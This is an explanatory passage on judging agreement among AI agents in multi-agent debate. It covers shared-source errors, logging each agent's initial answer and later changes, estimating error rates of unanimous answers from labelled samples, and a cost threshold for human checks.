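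It is harder to know how much to trust the agreement. Microsoft says users can choose an output "with higher confidence", but its help page gives no figures for how often agreed claims are right. The benchmark results suggest that agreement will often be informative, but they mostly cover short answers that a program can compare. A research report contains many claims, and a model has to decide which ones match those in another report. Agents that search the web may also find the same page. If both reports repeat an error from that page, the summary will list the error as a point of agreement even though it has only one source. Users can check for a shared source by comparing the citations as well as the conclusions.

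### What to record in use

Each agent's answer in round 0, before any discussion, is the most important thing to save. On the keystroke question, whose correct answer is (b), three agents might begin with b, c, c and end with c, c, c. If only the final answers were logged, the team would look unanimous, and a reader couldn't tell that it had started with a two-to-one split and that the one agent with the right answer had abandoned it.

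Every later change of answer is worth saving too, along with the round and the answers the agent had just read. On questions with known answers, these records show whether agents are mostly correcting mistakes or abandoning right answers. On other questions, they at least show whether the agents agreed from the start.

Users need a labelled sample to measure how often unanimous answers are wrong on their own questions. They can calculate the error rate separately for answers that are unanimous at round 0 and at the end of the discussion. Different kinds of question also need separate rates, as the gap between MedQA and MedXpertQA shows. Even if none of 100 unanimous answers is wrong, the true error rate could be as high as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 unanimous answers with no errors.

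The user can then use that error rate to decide when to accept an answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs $50 and a reliable check by a person costs $2. Checking is worthwhile if more than 2/50 = 4% of such answers are wrong. The user should therefore check even unanimous answers at MedQA's error rate of 13.4%, but it would be cheaper to accept them at the 0.5% that Liu measured on MATH-500. If no check is available and an error would be costly, the system should abstain.

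A check on the agents' agreement should use information they didn't already have, such as a current medical guideline, the result of running a program, or the judgment of someone who knows the subject. Another model is a weaker check because it may share the agents' error, and an agent that has already read the team's answer is weaker still.
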